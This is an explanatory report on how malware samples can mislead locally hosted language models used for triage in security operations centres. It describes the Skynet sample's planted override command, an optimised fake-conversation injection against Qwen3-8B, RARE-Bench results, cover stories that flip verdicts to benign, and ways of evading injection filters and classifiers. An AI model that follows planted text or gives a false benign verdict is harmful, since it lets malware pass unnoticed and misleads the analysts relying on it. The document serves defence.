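# Security risks of locally hosted language models for malware analysis in security operations centres

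## Malware triage with a locally hosted language model

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation for attacks and respond to them. Much of its work starts with a file nobody there has seen before, such as an email attachment, a download or an unexpected program on a server. Triage is the first quick judgement of such a file, and it determines whether anyone examines the file further. Analysts call the file a sample while they treat it as possibly malicious, and its final label (usually benign, suspicious or malicious) is called its verdict.

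Some SOCs now give part of this judgement to a large language model, which can explain program code in plain English and summarise pages of technical output in seconds. Many organisations rent such a model from a cloud provider. Others run a local model on hardware they control, usually an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In both cases, most of the model's input text comes from the sample. If the sample is malware, an adversary wrote it and could have chosen that text to influence the model.

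### Where the model sits

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on the annual survey of SOC staff by the training organisation SANS. Alerts from endpoint security software, which monitors each laptop or server, set off a response at 86% of respondents' SOCs, more than any other trigger. SOCs receive far more alerts than their analysts can read. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a detection pipeline for a very large company and scored each design by the share of attacks it found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day, because analysts' attention is much scarcer than computing power.

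Fast filters therefore run first. The architecture that Canale tested calls for software that extracts each new program in under 5 milliseconds and a small neural network that scores its raw bytes without running it (static analysis) in under 50 milliseconds. About a tenth of programs then go to a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs the file and records what it does (dynamic analysis). The language model comes last because it is slow. Canale measured 7 to 15 milliseconds for a static score and 0.9 to 6 seconds for a language model's answer on one alert.

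Canale's model reads an alert and up to 25 of the logged events behind it, and a "benign" answer with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert. Other systems give the model the file's contents. An attacker can put text in either input, since logs record command lines and file names, but a file can hold far more of it.

### One file, from collection to verdict

In *MARS*, Choi (2026) documents each step of a triage system for Windows and Linux programs. When the system receives a file, such as an unsigned Windows program that endpoint software has copied from an employee's laptop, it replaces the file's name with a neutral identifier, unless the name is part of the evidence.

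The next step is to convert the file to text. *Large Byte Model* (Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company CrowdStrike, points out that ordinary language models cannot answer questions about raw machine code, and presents an experimental model that can. The tools that translate machine code are expensive and make mistakes. A parser reads the file's headers, digital signature and list of imported functions, which are the parts of Windows the program uses, such as those for opening a network connection. It also extracts printable strings, which are runs of readable characters, including web addresses, error messages and commands. Pattern-matching rules flag known malware traits. If the program is packed, meaning compressed or encrypted until it runs, the parser and rules may find very little.

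A decompiler then turns the machine code back into readable, source-like code. Choi uses Ghidra, which is free. A large program may hold thousands of functions, so the system has to choose among them. It drops the trivial ones, prioritises those that still have a name from their developer, ranks by size and stops at a fixed limit. Although these criteria are sensible for legitimate software, a malware author can set both the names and the sizes, and so has some influence over which code reaches the model.

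Decompiler output is itself also unreliable. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*, an account of a system for macOS malware, describes single-tool reports full of decompiler artefacts, dead code and capabilities the model had invented. If a SOC also wants evidence from execution, Choi's system can run the sample in a virtual machine for 60 seconds and add the files, processes and network traffic it observes.

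The system sorts and trims all of this into one evidence bundle, which it places in a prompt. In the prompt, Choi marks strings, commands and decompiled text as untrusted data, tells the model not to follow instructions inside them, and warns it against treating one suspicious function as proof of malice. The model replies in a fixed format with a label (benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown), a confidence value and a short justification. Choi cautions that the justification may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its label.

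Alternatively, the model can list only claims about the program's behaviour, and a fixed formula can turn them into a verdict. People can inspect the formula, which is an apparent safety advantage. Choi compared this method with asking for the label directly, using 1,195 programs and six models, including Google's cloud-hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight Gemma4-31B. Asking directly was more accurate with every model, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The formula method was also less robust when Choi removed certain indicator fields from the evidence, losing more of the malware than the direct method did. Another set of claims and weights might do better, but these results give designers an accuracy reason to base the whole verdict on one response from a model that has just read the sample's text.

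### The parts of a local installation

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, has published complete instructions for a local setup on one desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card. The setup uses Devstral, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. The model runs on an inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests to it. Talos chose Ollama for its simplicity. The analyst opens the sample in IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler and decompiler, and types requests into Cline, an extension for the code editor VS Code. Another server connects the model to IDA Pro through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to a language model.

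Reduced-precision weights allow models of this size to run on such hardware. The weights of a 24-billion-parameter model fill 48 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter but only 12 GB at four bits, with some loss of quality. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, note that with four-bit weights even a 72-billion-parameter model fits on a single graphics processor, though it needs a much bigger one than Talos used.

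The Talos setup handles a request in a loop. Cline combines the descriptions of all available tools, general instructions and the analyst's question into a single prompt and sends it to Ollama. Devstral's reply may call a tool, such as one that decompiles a given function. The MCP server passes the call to a plugin inside IDA Pro, which returns the decompiled code. Cline adds this code to the existing prompt and sends it again, and the loop repeats until the model produces a report. The components can run on separate machines, with the malware confined to one of them. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so this layout requires opening the Ollama server to the network.

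Talos ran the same three requests through this setup and through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a cloud-hosted model now several generations old. The sample was IcedID, a well-documented piece of malware with about 37 functions.

| Request | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (cloud) | Devstral 24B (local) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the program from its entry point | 18 min, $2.91, 13 functions covered | 22 min 34 s, 4 functions covered |
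| Explain one function | 4 min, $1.09, 1 function covered | 18 min 1 s, 4 functions covered |
| Rename all remaining unknown functions | 11 min 24 s, $13.24, 20 functions covered | 46 min 8 s over several attempts, 30 functions covered |

One small sample is not enough to measure accuracy, and Talos concedes that both models may have been trained on published analyses of IcedID. The timings are more useful, and they depend on the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (word fragments). Talos set the local window to 100,000 tokens, and at that size some of the work had already spilled over from the graphics card to the much slower main processor. With smaller windows, the server cut off part of the prompt and the model hallucinated. Even at 100,000 tokens, Devstral kept stopping after a dozen functions, probably because its instructions had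 dropped out of the window.

Talos also deliberately left out of the prompts that the file was malicious, because when told this, the model judged every function to be malicious. A single line of context could bias the whole analysis, and people other than the analyst, such as the malware's author, can supply context.

*Defending at Machine-Speed*, from the log-analysis vendor Splunk, tests a much simpler installation, with no disassembler or other tools. Local models of 7 to 8 billion parameters read a script in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows, and label it "malicious" or "benign" before an analyst looks at it. On 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign scripts, the best model, Llama 3 8B, reached a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.80. It therefore flagged roughly one in four benign scripts, although Splunk describes the false positives as few. That rate would be hard for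 analysts to manage in a queue where most scripts are harmless. Splunk took its scripts from earlier research, so the perfect recall is little evidence that the model would catch scripts written by someone who expects a language model to read them.

Small models have trouble with longer investigations even when no attacker interferes. Liu and Wang gave open-weight models simulated alerts from a web service and let them choose which logs to query. Qwen2.5-7B reached a verified verdict in 8 to 13% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B asked for another query in all 3,389 of its decisions and never finished. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 did finish, but without extra structure they labelled 25% and 37% of the incidents that needed action as benign. When Liu and Wang moved the choice of queries and the decision to stop into an ordinary program outside the model, Qwen2.5-7B completed every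 case. The program completed 92% without a language model, so it is unclear how much the model contributed. The study tested 2024 models on alerts rather than files and did not cover prompt injection.

Newer work tries to improve the performance of small models by combining them. *Small, Free, and Effective* (ElZemity, Li and Arief, 2026), a paper for the security conference RAID 2026, used structured questions about malware to test eleven small open-weight models, three models with extra training on security text, and six frontier models. The models worked from detonation reports, the logs a sandbox produces, and never saw the raw file. The best of four designs paired Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, with Foundation-Sec-8B, a security specialist. One stage collects evidence from the report, and the models then debate what it means.

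The two small models, which fit on modest hardware, together answered 35.30% of questions correctly. On their own, the best security-trained model scored 22.54% and the best frontier model 34.77%. The comparison with the frontier model favours the small models, because the frontier model ran without the evidence stage. With that stage, Google's Gemini scored 38.22%, less than three points above the small models. Every system got more than 60% of the questions wrong. The score also counts answers about behaviour, so it does not measure the rate of correct verdicts.

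### Why SOCs keep the model in-house

Confidentiality is the most common reason given for hosting the model locally. A suspicious document may be a real contract that someone altered, and malware built for one victim can contain that victim's server names and passwords. Talos warns that users should assume a cloud service receives everything about the file, and that sharing this information may break an employer's or client's rules. Splunk also justifies its local models by saying that the data stays inside the network.

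Legal limits on data transfer also favour local hosting. Data-protection law such as the EU's restricts sending personal data abroad, and Crowley lists data sovereignty among the unresolved questions that hold SOCs back from moving to the cloud, though that finding concerns SOC infrastructure in general, not language models. Some networks have no outside connection at all, but evidence on how common they are is thin. daily.dev's *CyberSecQwen-4B*, which summarises a post by the developers of a small security model, repeats their argument that isolated networks are common in defensive work but gives no count.

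Provider restrictions are a more recent reason to host a model locally. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for extracting attackers' addresses and similar clues from malicious scripts, had to drop Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 because both refused the samples. Providers also retire models. Choi lost access to two partway through the research for this reason, whereas a SOC that stores an open-weight model on its own disk can keep using it.

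Whether local hosting saves money depends largely on volume. The three requests on one small file cost Talos $17.24 in the cloud. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) uses only cheaper models because the biggest ones are too expensive for triage at high volume, but three of its five are proprietary, so this supports using small models more than hosting them locally. Canale found the cloud cheaper at 80 calls a day, and local hosting worthwhile once the volume keeps a graphics processor busy or when the data may not leave the premises. *Small world*, from Sophos, another security vendor, argues that the hardware to run a large model over billions of events is beyond the reach of many companies. A small SOC probably should not buy a server for local triage just to save money. Some designs use both local and cloud models. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient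 and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025), for example, keeps sensitive analysis on the premises and leaves light routing decisions to the cloud.

There seems to be no reliable figure for how many SOCs run a local model. In Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, 79% use artificial intelligence or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. The 20% figure for those who build their own tools covers machine learning of every kind and does not show where the models run, so it does not measure local hosting. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a vendor survey, reports generative AI in 77% of security stacks but acknowledges that some respondents may be confusing one type of AI with another. Practitioners do use local models on real malware. CONFidence's *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis with Local Open-Source LLMs* (2026), a conference session, demonstrated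 them on the Xloader family, but it does not show how common the practice is.

### What the malware author controls and can see

The malware author controls every byte of the sample and, through it, much of the evidence bundle, to varying degrees. Strings, function names and descriptive header fields can hold anything, because the program usually runs the same whatever they contain. Imported functions are harder to fake because malware that needs the network must call network functions, although it can keep them off the import list by looking them up while running. Adding material is much easier than removing it, since harmless-looking functions that never execute only make the file larger. A sandbox log records events that happened, but the malware author chose the file names and messages in it.

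In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) distinguishes which tool created a record from who controls its contents, and treats the two together as the record's provenance. A trustworthy tool can accurately copy a string from a file even when the string is false. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the attacker has no access to the analyst's instructions, the analysis tools or the rules that decide which tool actions may run. The defender controls all of these, and also chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides what a verdict triggers. This assumption is a reasonable starting point, but a tampered model file or a vulnerability in the inference server would break it.

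According to Liu and Wang, the attacker wants the investigation to end with a benign verdict or with no verdict. A model that crashes, refuses or runs out of space raises no alarm, and whether the file then gets through depends on how the SOC handles files without a verdict.

An outside attacker normally cannot see the SOC's prompt, its thresholds or the model's report, but much of the rest is public. Ghidra and Ollama are free, and the MCP server in Talos's recipe is on GitHub. The attacker can also download the popular open-weight models and privately test a sample against each of them, as often as necessary, before sending it to anyone. The attacker must guess which model a given SOC runs, but the list of likely models is fairly short. The attacker also gets some feedback after sending the malware, because if it keeps connecting to the attacker's server from the victim's network, triage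 has probably not stopped it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to change what a model does by placing text in material it will read. The attack is indirect because the SOC's pipeline, rather than the attacker, extracts the text from the sample and passes it to the model.

The weakness arises because the inference server joins the SOC's instructions, the tool descriptions and the decompiled code into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates a likely continuation of the whole sequence. Special markers show where the system's instructions end and other material begins, and training teaches the model to give the instructions more weight, but this is only a learned tendency. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Engineers could fix this properly by having the program send the command and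 the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It has to interpret the sample's text to be useful, and the same computation that works out what a string means also determines how the model responds to it.

Any assistant that reads outside text has this problem, but a malware triage model is more exposed than an email summariser, which mostly reads messages from people who mean no harm. Triage handles hostile files, and the files that matter most to the SOC come from attackers with a reason to mislead the model. An average success rate over ordinary samples is therefore a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker who finds wording that works can put it into every copy of the malware.

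Choi and Canale both instruct their models to treat the contents of the sample or log as untrusted. This warning is worth including, and Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that presenting sample text strictly as data helps but does not stop every attack. The warning is part of the same text sequence as the untrusted contents, and how closely the model follows it when processing those contents depends on the model's training.

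## Text in a sample that the model takes as an instruction

### How a string gets from the file into the prompt

Santos-Grueiro gives a harmless example of an injected instruction. A small program contains a line of text worded like an analyst's note, with advice to skip the network checks because the file is only a benign configuration parser. The program runs the same with or without the line.

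If the malware author had written the line as a comment in the source code, it would not be in the compiled file, because compilers discard comments. Most compilers also drop text that the program never uses, but they have to keep any text it does use, however trivially, usually in an area for read-only data. Legitimate programs keep their error messages there too, so a readable sentence in that area is not unusual.

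A string extractor lists the line along with hundreds of others. The decompiler works one function at a time and prints the line wherever a function refers to it, which can be in the middle of the code the model is about to explain. Both tools are working correctly. The pipeline then pastes their output into the prompt, where the line becomes a dozen or so tokens in the same sequence as the analyst's request.

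A line planted in the sample does its damage by changing the model's next step, which in an agent like the one Talos built is usually a choice of tool call. The model might otherwise retrieve the functions that open network connections, but the planted line may lead it to skip that call and write a report describing the program as a configuration parser. The network code is still in the file, but the model never retrieved it. An analyst may not notice, since a report that omits a check can look much like a report on a program where the check found nothing.

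Santos-Grueiro counts the attack as successful only if the model's output shows that it took the line as guidance from the analyst, for example by changing its plan. A model that quotes the line or flags it as suspicious, and then continues the network checks, has handled it safely.

### Skynet and other blunt commands

At least one malware author has put instructions to a language model in a real sample. In early June 2025 someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program, which its author had named Skynet. Skynet checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, reads the user's private login key for remote servers, and starts a hidden client for the anonymity network Tor. It also builds an English string with instructions for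 any model that reads the code to forget its earlier instructions, take on an unrelated job and state that it has detected no malware.

Check Point Research gave the code to two of OpenAI's cloud-hosted models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the request and went on with the analysis.

Check Point Research attributes the failure to poor prompt writing and suspects several other causes, but did not test which of them mattered. Two causes seem likely. First, a bare command to forget everything is the best-known form of prompt injection, and developers train their models to resist it. Second, the text is muddled. It asks for the no-malware statement only as a sign that the model has understood its new job, so even an obedient model might not have treated the statement as a verdict.

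Skynet looks unfinished. It sets up resources that it never uses, and it prints the stolen files to the screen instead of sending them to anyone. It is good evidence that malware authors are thinking about language models, but it is not evidence of a successful attack. A SOC with a local model can also learn very little from it, because Check Point Research tested no small open-weight model, and resistance to blunt commands depends on training, which varies between models.

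Later tests on cloud models had mixed results. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added explicit override commands to 35 programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled malicious, and none of the labels changed to benign. In *Bypassing AI Malware Analysis with Prompt Injection*, Melo (2025) wrote a calculator that secretly gave an outsider remote control of the computer. Google's command-line assistant, Gemini CLI, flagged the program, but missed the threat after Melo added injected text at the top of the source code. GitHub Copilot also missed the threat in the altered code. The test, published on a security vendor's blog, used one program in readable source code and gave no count of repeated trials, so it shows that injected text can mislead a cloud product but not how often.

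### An attack tuned to a local model

The most direct evidence on local models comes from *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, by Crawford, Phillips and McClure of the Naval Postgraduate School in California. They attacked an installation very similar to Talos's. It also used Cline as the agent software, but Ghidra instead of IDA Pro as the decompiler. The model was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, running in LM Studio, a desktop program for local models.

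Unlike Skynet's, their injected text imitates part of the conversation history. Cline sends the model this whole history with every request, including the model's own messages and tool calls. Inside a decompiled function, the injected text makes it look as if the tool's result has ended and the model has found an error, run the decompiler again and received better code. That code belongs to another program, and the model explains it while still following the analyst's original instruction.

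Crawford and colleagues automated the search for convincing wording by adapting AutoDAN, a method that other researchers had developed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. It starts with a set of candidate wordings and scores each one by the probability the model assigns to the report the attacker wants, calculated by adding up the log-probabilities of the report's tokens. It keeps the candidates with the best scores, mixes their parts, replaces some words with synonyms and repeats until the model produces the false report.

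This calculation needs the model's exact probabilities, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read. It also has to fit on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, which limits the search to models of about 8 billion parameters, and the model must accept prompts of around 20,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B was one of the few models that met both conditions. A SOC might choose such a model for the same reasons, so some of the models best suited to modest hardware are also the easiest to attack in this way.

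Crawford and colleagues tested four small programs. One prints a greeting, but the agent reported that it prints the first ten Fibonacci numbers. Another creates a particular file if it does not already exist, but the agent reported that it adds two numbers. The remaining two programs have two functions each, and the agent misdescribed both. All four attacks also worked unchanged when the agent ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model 15 times the size of Qwen3-8B. The larger model listed the greeting among the program's printed strings but ignored it in its conclusion. In another case, it explained the leftover text as reused old code.

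An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly which model a SOC runs. However, Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, found that the attack carries over less reliably. They made 20 attack programs using Qwen3-8B. All 20 deceived Qwen3-8B, as expected, because the search had optimised them for that model. On GPT-OSS-120B the success rate was 65%, which is still useful to an attacker.

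The method would be much harder to use on real malware. Ghidra cuts off any string longer than 2,048 characters, and the false history, including the substitute code, has to fit within that limit. If Ghidra cuts the history short, the attack fails and the model may detect the attempt. Each function also needs its own injected string, and the substitute program must have the same number of functions with the same names. This is manageable for two functions, but the IcedID sample that Talos used had about 37, and large programs have thousands. An attacker could try to end the analysis early with a single string in the main function, although the model might analyse the other functions anyway. Crawford and colleagues also admit that a human analyst would quickly spot such a long, odd string.

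Neither paper used malware, and both measured false descriptions of programs rather than false verdicts. A triage model that describes a program as only adding two numbers would presumably label it benign, but neither paper tested this.

### How RARE-Bench isolates the effect of planted text

Demonstrations like these leave some doubt about the cause. A model that makes a mistake on a program with planted text might have made the same mistake on the original program, or the extra text might simply have confused it. Santos-Grueiro built a benchmark, RARE-Bench, to separate these possibilities.

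Each test starts with a small, harmless C program for Linux, such as one that parses a configuration file or a network protocol. Santos-Grueiro compiles it in several versions. The clean version has nothing added, the adversarial version contains planted text, and a control version contains added material with no attack. An automated check runs the versions on fixed inputs and confirms that they produce the same output and side effects. For each attack, a written record specifies in advance which answer in which field of the model's response counts as a success. If a model proposes the planted action for the adversarial version but not for the clean one, the planted text is the most likely reason.

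In one set of programs, the added material changed between about 2,900 and 6,700 bytes across at least 14 sections of the file. The benchmark therefore compares two whole builds, and a result cannot be attributed to one sentence. The programs are synthetic, so the results do not show how common such attacks are in real malware.

The most carefully controlled test, which Santos-Grueiro calls the holdout, ran two models, OpenAI's cloud-hosted GPT-5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, on 20 new programs. Each adversarial program contained text requesting an unsafe tool action. Santos-Grueiro fixed the programs, prompts, success criteria and analysis code before collecting any responses. The table shows how often the two models proposed the requested action in this test and in a later one on 16 other programs.

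| Test | How the model received the sample's text | Cases in which it proposed the planted action |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout, clean programs | Mixed with the rest of the prompt | 0 of 40 |
| Holdout, adversarial programs | Mixed with the rest of the prompt | 35 of 40 |
| Holdout, adversarial programs | Marked as data, apart from the analyst's instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Tool workflow, adversarial programs | As structured records from three analysis tools | 0 of 32 |

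When the sample's text was mixed into the prompt, the planted text raised the rate of unsafe proposals by 87.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 75 to 97.5). Repeat runs on four programs that Santos-Grueiro had selected beforehand showed the same difference. This is strong evidence that a string compiled into a program can change the next step of a model, including one released in 2026.

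In Santos-Grueiro's test, marking the text as data cut the number of unsafe proposals from 35 to 15. Every SOC should do this, as Choi does, because it takes almost no effort. But the attack still worked in more than a third of cases, and an attacker needs only one file to get through. A separate program that had to approve every tool request blocked the remaining 15 proposals. A measure similar to marking also helped against samples that contain a false explanation instead of an instruction. When Choi and colleagues warned Gemini 2.5 Pro that the strings were attacker-controlled, the number of wrong benign verdicts fell by about half.

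A separate result for DeepSeek-V3.2, the open-weight model, would be the most useful figure for a SOC choosing a local model, but Santos-Grueiro reports this test only for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.5 combined. Each model analysed 20 programs, and together they proposed the planted action in 35 of 40 analyses, so each proposed it at least 15 times. Both were clearly vulnerable. With the text marked as data, the combined total was 15, and DeepSeek-V3.2 could account for none or all of these, so the results do not show how much marking helps it. Santos-Grueiro also reached both models through outside providers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is far too large for a desktop computer like the one Talos used. There is no equivalent measurement for models of 8 to 24 billion parameters.

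The last row of the table shows that 35 of 40 is not a general success rate. In the tool workflow, Ghidra and two other analysis programs extracted the planted text and the models received it in all 32 sessions, but neither model ever proposed the action. The programs, the format of the records and the choice of available tools all differed from the holdout, and Santos-Grueiro did not test which difference was responsible. How a pipeline presents the sample's text seems to matter a great deal, but these results do not show which presentation is safe.

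### Why a larger study found a much weaker effect

Before the holdout, Santos-Grueiro ran a broader study with 30 programs and 11,520 model calls. It included GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two cloud-hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no protection in the prompt, the models gave the answer the attacker wanted in 38 of 480 cases (7.9%).

Even this small figure overstates the attack's effect, because the models sometimes gave the same answer for clean programs. In the 437 matched pairs of responses that Santos-Grueiro could compare, the unwanted answer appeared in 35 of the adversarial responses and 18 of the clean ones. The difference is 3.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 9.6, so this study alone cannot rule out that the planted material had no effect.

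The broad study and the holdout measured different things. Only a third of the adversarial programs in the broad study were designed to plant an instruction. The others contained misleading evidence or text disguised as notes from an earlier analysis. In the holdout, all 35 successes came from planted instructions. The holdout also used an action that the models never proposed for a clean program, so any proposal of it stood out. In the broad study, the background rate was about half the attack rate, which makes an effect much harder to detect.

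Many responses in the broad study also could not be scored, because they lacked the field that would have shown whether the attack had worked or were too unclear. Of 5,760 adversarial responses that had a clean partner, only 1,778 gave a usable comparison. Santos-Grueiro listed the success criteria after collecting the responses but before analysing them, and therefore calls the results exploratory. In the holdout, every response was readable and in the required format.

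The holdout experiment is more reliable than the broad study and more relevant to a SOC facing a capable attacker. Such an attacker can refine the wording privately before sending anything, and the holdout shows how bad the result can be when the wording suits the prompt. The broad study is a better guide to careless attempts such as Skynet, most of which will probably fail.

The broad study also tested protections. With only stronger instructions in the prompt, the adversarial and clean programs each produced the unwanted answer 28 times in 436 pairs. Combining stronger instructions with structured fields, removal of instruction-like text and a final check on the output did somewhat better. On the 374 cases that Santos-Grueiro could compare directly, the shift between clean and adversarial programs was 8.6 percentage points lower with the combination than with no protection (confidence interval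 3.0 to 15.6). The final check contributed nothing to this reduction. It let through all 28 bad answers that reached it, mostly because it inspected a different part of the response.

### Filtering the text before the model reads it

A SOC could also check the text for injected instructions before it reaches the model, and either remove them or stop the analysis. Crawford and McClure tested two such filters on the 20 attack programs they had made with Qwen3-8B.

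The simpler filter searches for the bracketed markers that separate turns in a model's conversation, which the attack text imitates. Ordinary C code rarely contains anything similar, and the filter raised no false alarms on the test data. But it is easy to defeat, and it missed all 20 programs after Crawford and McClure changed the style of the brackets. The altered brackets made the imitation less exact, which lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 100% to 40%. On GPT-OSS-120B the rate only fell from 65% to 50%, so the filter offers less protection to a SOC with the larger model.

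The other filter is a classifier. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open-weight model, converts each piece of tool output into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses these to estimate the probability that the text contains an attack. Crawford and McClure trained the classifier on output from 100 harmless programs and 40 attacked ones. It is small enough to run on almost any machine that can host a triage model.

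On the test data, the classifier found every attack, but one in six of its alarms was false. Given its overall accuracy, that implies a false alarm on roughly 3% of harmless texts. A pipeline would apply the classifier to every function it sends to the model, so a program with dozens of functions would often trigger at least one false alarm, and a SOC could not stop the analysis each time. The test set was small, so the true rate could be quite different.

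The classifier detected all 20 attack programs from the lists of strings extracted from the files, both before and after the change of brackets. In the decompiled code, it flagged only 15 of the 24 functions that contained injected text. This may be because the classifier averages over the whole text, so the surrounding code dilutes the signal, but Crawford and McClure did not test this.

A filter that checks only the string list can miss injected text, even though detection there was perfect. String extractors and decompilers use different rules to decide where a piece of text ends, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Crawford and McClure hid the injected text from the string list in all 20 programs while leaving it visible in the decompiled code, and 18 of the attacks still succeeded against Qwen3-8B. A filter has to check the exact text that the model will receive, which for an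 agent with a decompiler includes decompiled code, where the classifier did worse.

Crawford and McClure then changed the search to look for text that would both deceive the triage model and get a low score from the classifier on the decompiled code. It succeeded for 13 of the 20 programs. The test gave the attacker the classifier's exact scores, which is realistic for a published filter or one in a product that attackers can buy, but an outsider would not have these scores for a filter that a SOC had trained privately. The search failed on the other seven programs, so a classifier does make attacks harder. It is worth having as one layer of protection, but a SOC should not treat a file that passes it as free of injected text.

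### The argument that no complete fix exists

Many security professionals compare prompt injection with SQL injection, the old attack on databases through web forms. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on this comparison. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, accepts that the two attacks look alike but argues that the database fix has no counterpart in a language model. Training a model to prioritise instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

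The experiments so far fit this view. Marking the text and filtering it both reduced the attack success rate, but neither brought it close to zero against an attack designed to get through. These results do not prove that a complete fix is impossible. Blunt commands fail on some cloud models, which suggests that training may continue to improve resistance. But a SOC deciding what to deploy now would be unwise to rely on a fix that nobody has demonstrated.

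David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually repair an ordinary program with this flaw. If they cannot repair a language model, they have to use conventional software to limit what it can do when it is confused. David C cites a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Applied strictly to malware triage, this rule would stop a model that has read a suspicious file from doing anything the file's author may not do, including closing the alert. Few SOCs would accept this, because closing alerts is much of what they want the model for. David C says a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a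 language model.

The NCSC post also recommends keeping detailed logs, partly because an attacker will probably need several attempts, and failed tool calls could reveal the early ones. This advice is less useful for a SOC that runs a popular open-weight model. An attacker can make the failed attempts on a private copy of the model, as Crawford and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B, so the SOC's logs will record only the finished attack.

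## False explanations and repeated evidence

A malware author can mislead a model without giving it any instruction. In a cover-story attack, the sample contains a false but coherent account of what the program is, which makes its suspicious features look legitimate. Marking the sample's text as data is little help, because the SOC still wants the model to treat that text as evidence about the program, and the story is false evidence. A filter that looks for injected instructions would probably miss the story too.

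### Why a story can succeed where a command fails

In *ALIBI*, Choi and colleagues also added a cover story to the 35 programs on which override commands had failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 30 of them from malicious to benign.

Many features that suggest malware also have legitimate uses. A program that intercepts keystrokes, captures the screen, reads the clipboard and restarts after every reboot could be spyware or security software, which monitors a computer by similar means. Both may import much the same functions, so the model needs other evidence to tell them apart, and the file's strings are an obvious source. If the strings describe a security product and present the monitoring as its normal work, the suspicious features match what such a product would contain. The model may still list every feature correctly, but it no longer treats them as evidence of malware.

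With an override command, an attacker tells the model to return a verdict that contradicts both the evidence and the SOC's instructions, without offering a false explanation for the evidence. A false explanation doesn't conflict with those instructions. The model still weighs and explains the evidence as instructed, but reaches the wrong verdict because it accepts one false premise.

### Results for three cloud-hosted models

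Choi and colleagues took 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, and added the story to each one in a small section that never runs. They left the code and imports unchanged and inferred that the malware would still work, but didn't run it to check. A parser extracted file details, imported functions and printable strings for the model. The model received no decompiled code or sandbox log, either of which might have contradicted the story.

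Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of the 50 original files malicious. The main results cover only these 35, because the attack's effect cannot be measured on files that the model already misses. Choi and colleagues fixed the story in advance, and each model analysed each altered file once. A second test used 40 Linux samples and a version of the story adapted to Linux. The table shows the verdicts on the altered files, with some counts calculated from the rates and averages that Choi and colleagues published.

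| Samples | Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Windows | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 35 Windows | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| 35 Windows | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 40 Linux | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| 40 Linux | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 39 |
| 40 Linux | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 37 |

The attack changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict from malicious to benign on 30 of 35 Windows files, a success rate of 85.7%. Choi and colleagues also measure how far each verdict fell on a scale that rises from benign through unknown and suspicious to malicious. Unknown ranks near the bottom because it prompts no immediate action. Thirty verdicts fell three levels, from malicious to benign, and one fell a single level, so the average fall across the 35 files is (30 × 3 + 1) / 35 = 2.60 levels.

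GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a benign verdict, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the Windows files below malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 15. These figures may overstate the attack's effect, because Choi and colleagues selected the 35 files by Gemini's verdicts on the originals and counted every lower verdict from the other models as a downgrade, even if the model might have given the original file the same verdict. GPT-5.5 Pro labelled at least nine of the Windows files suspicious both with and without the story. If all nine are among the 35, the story lowered the model's verdict on at most 16 files, not 25.

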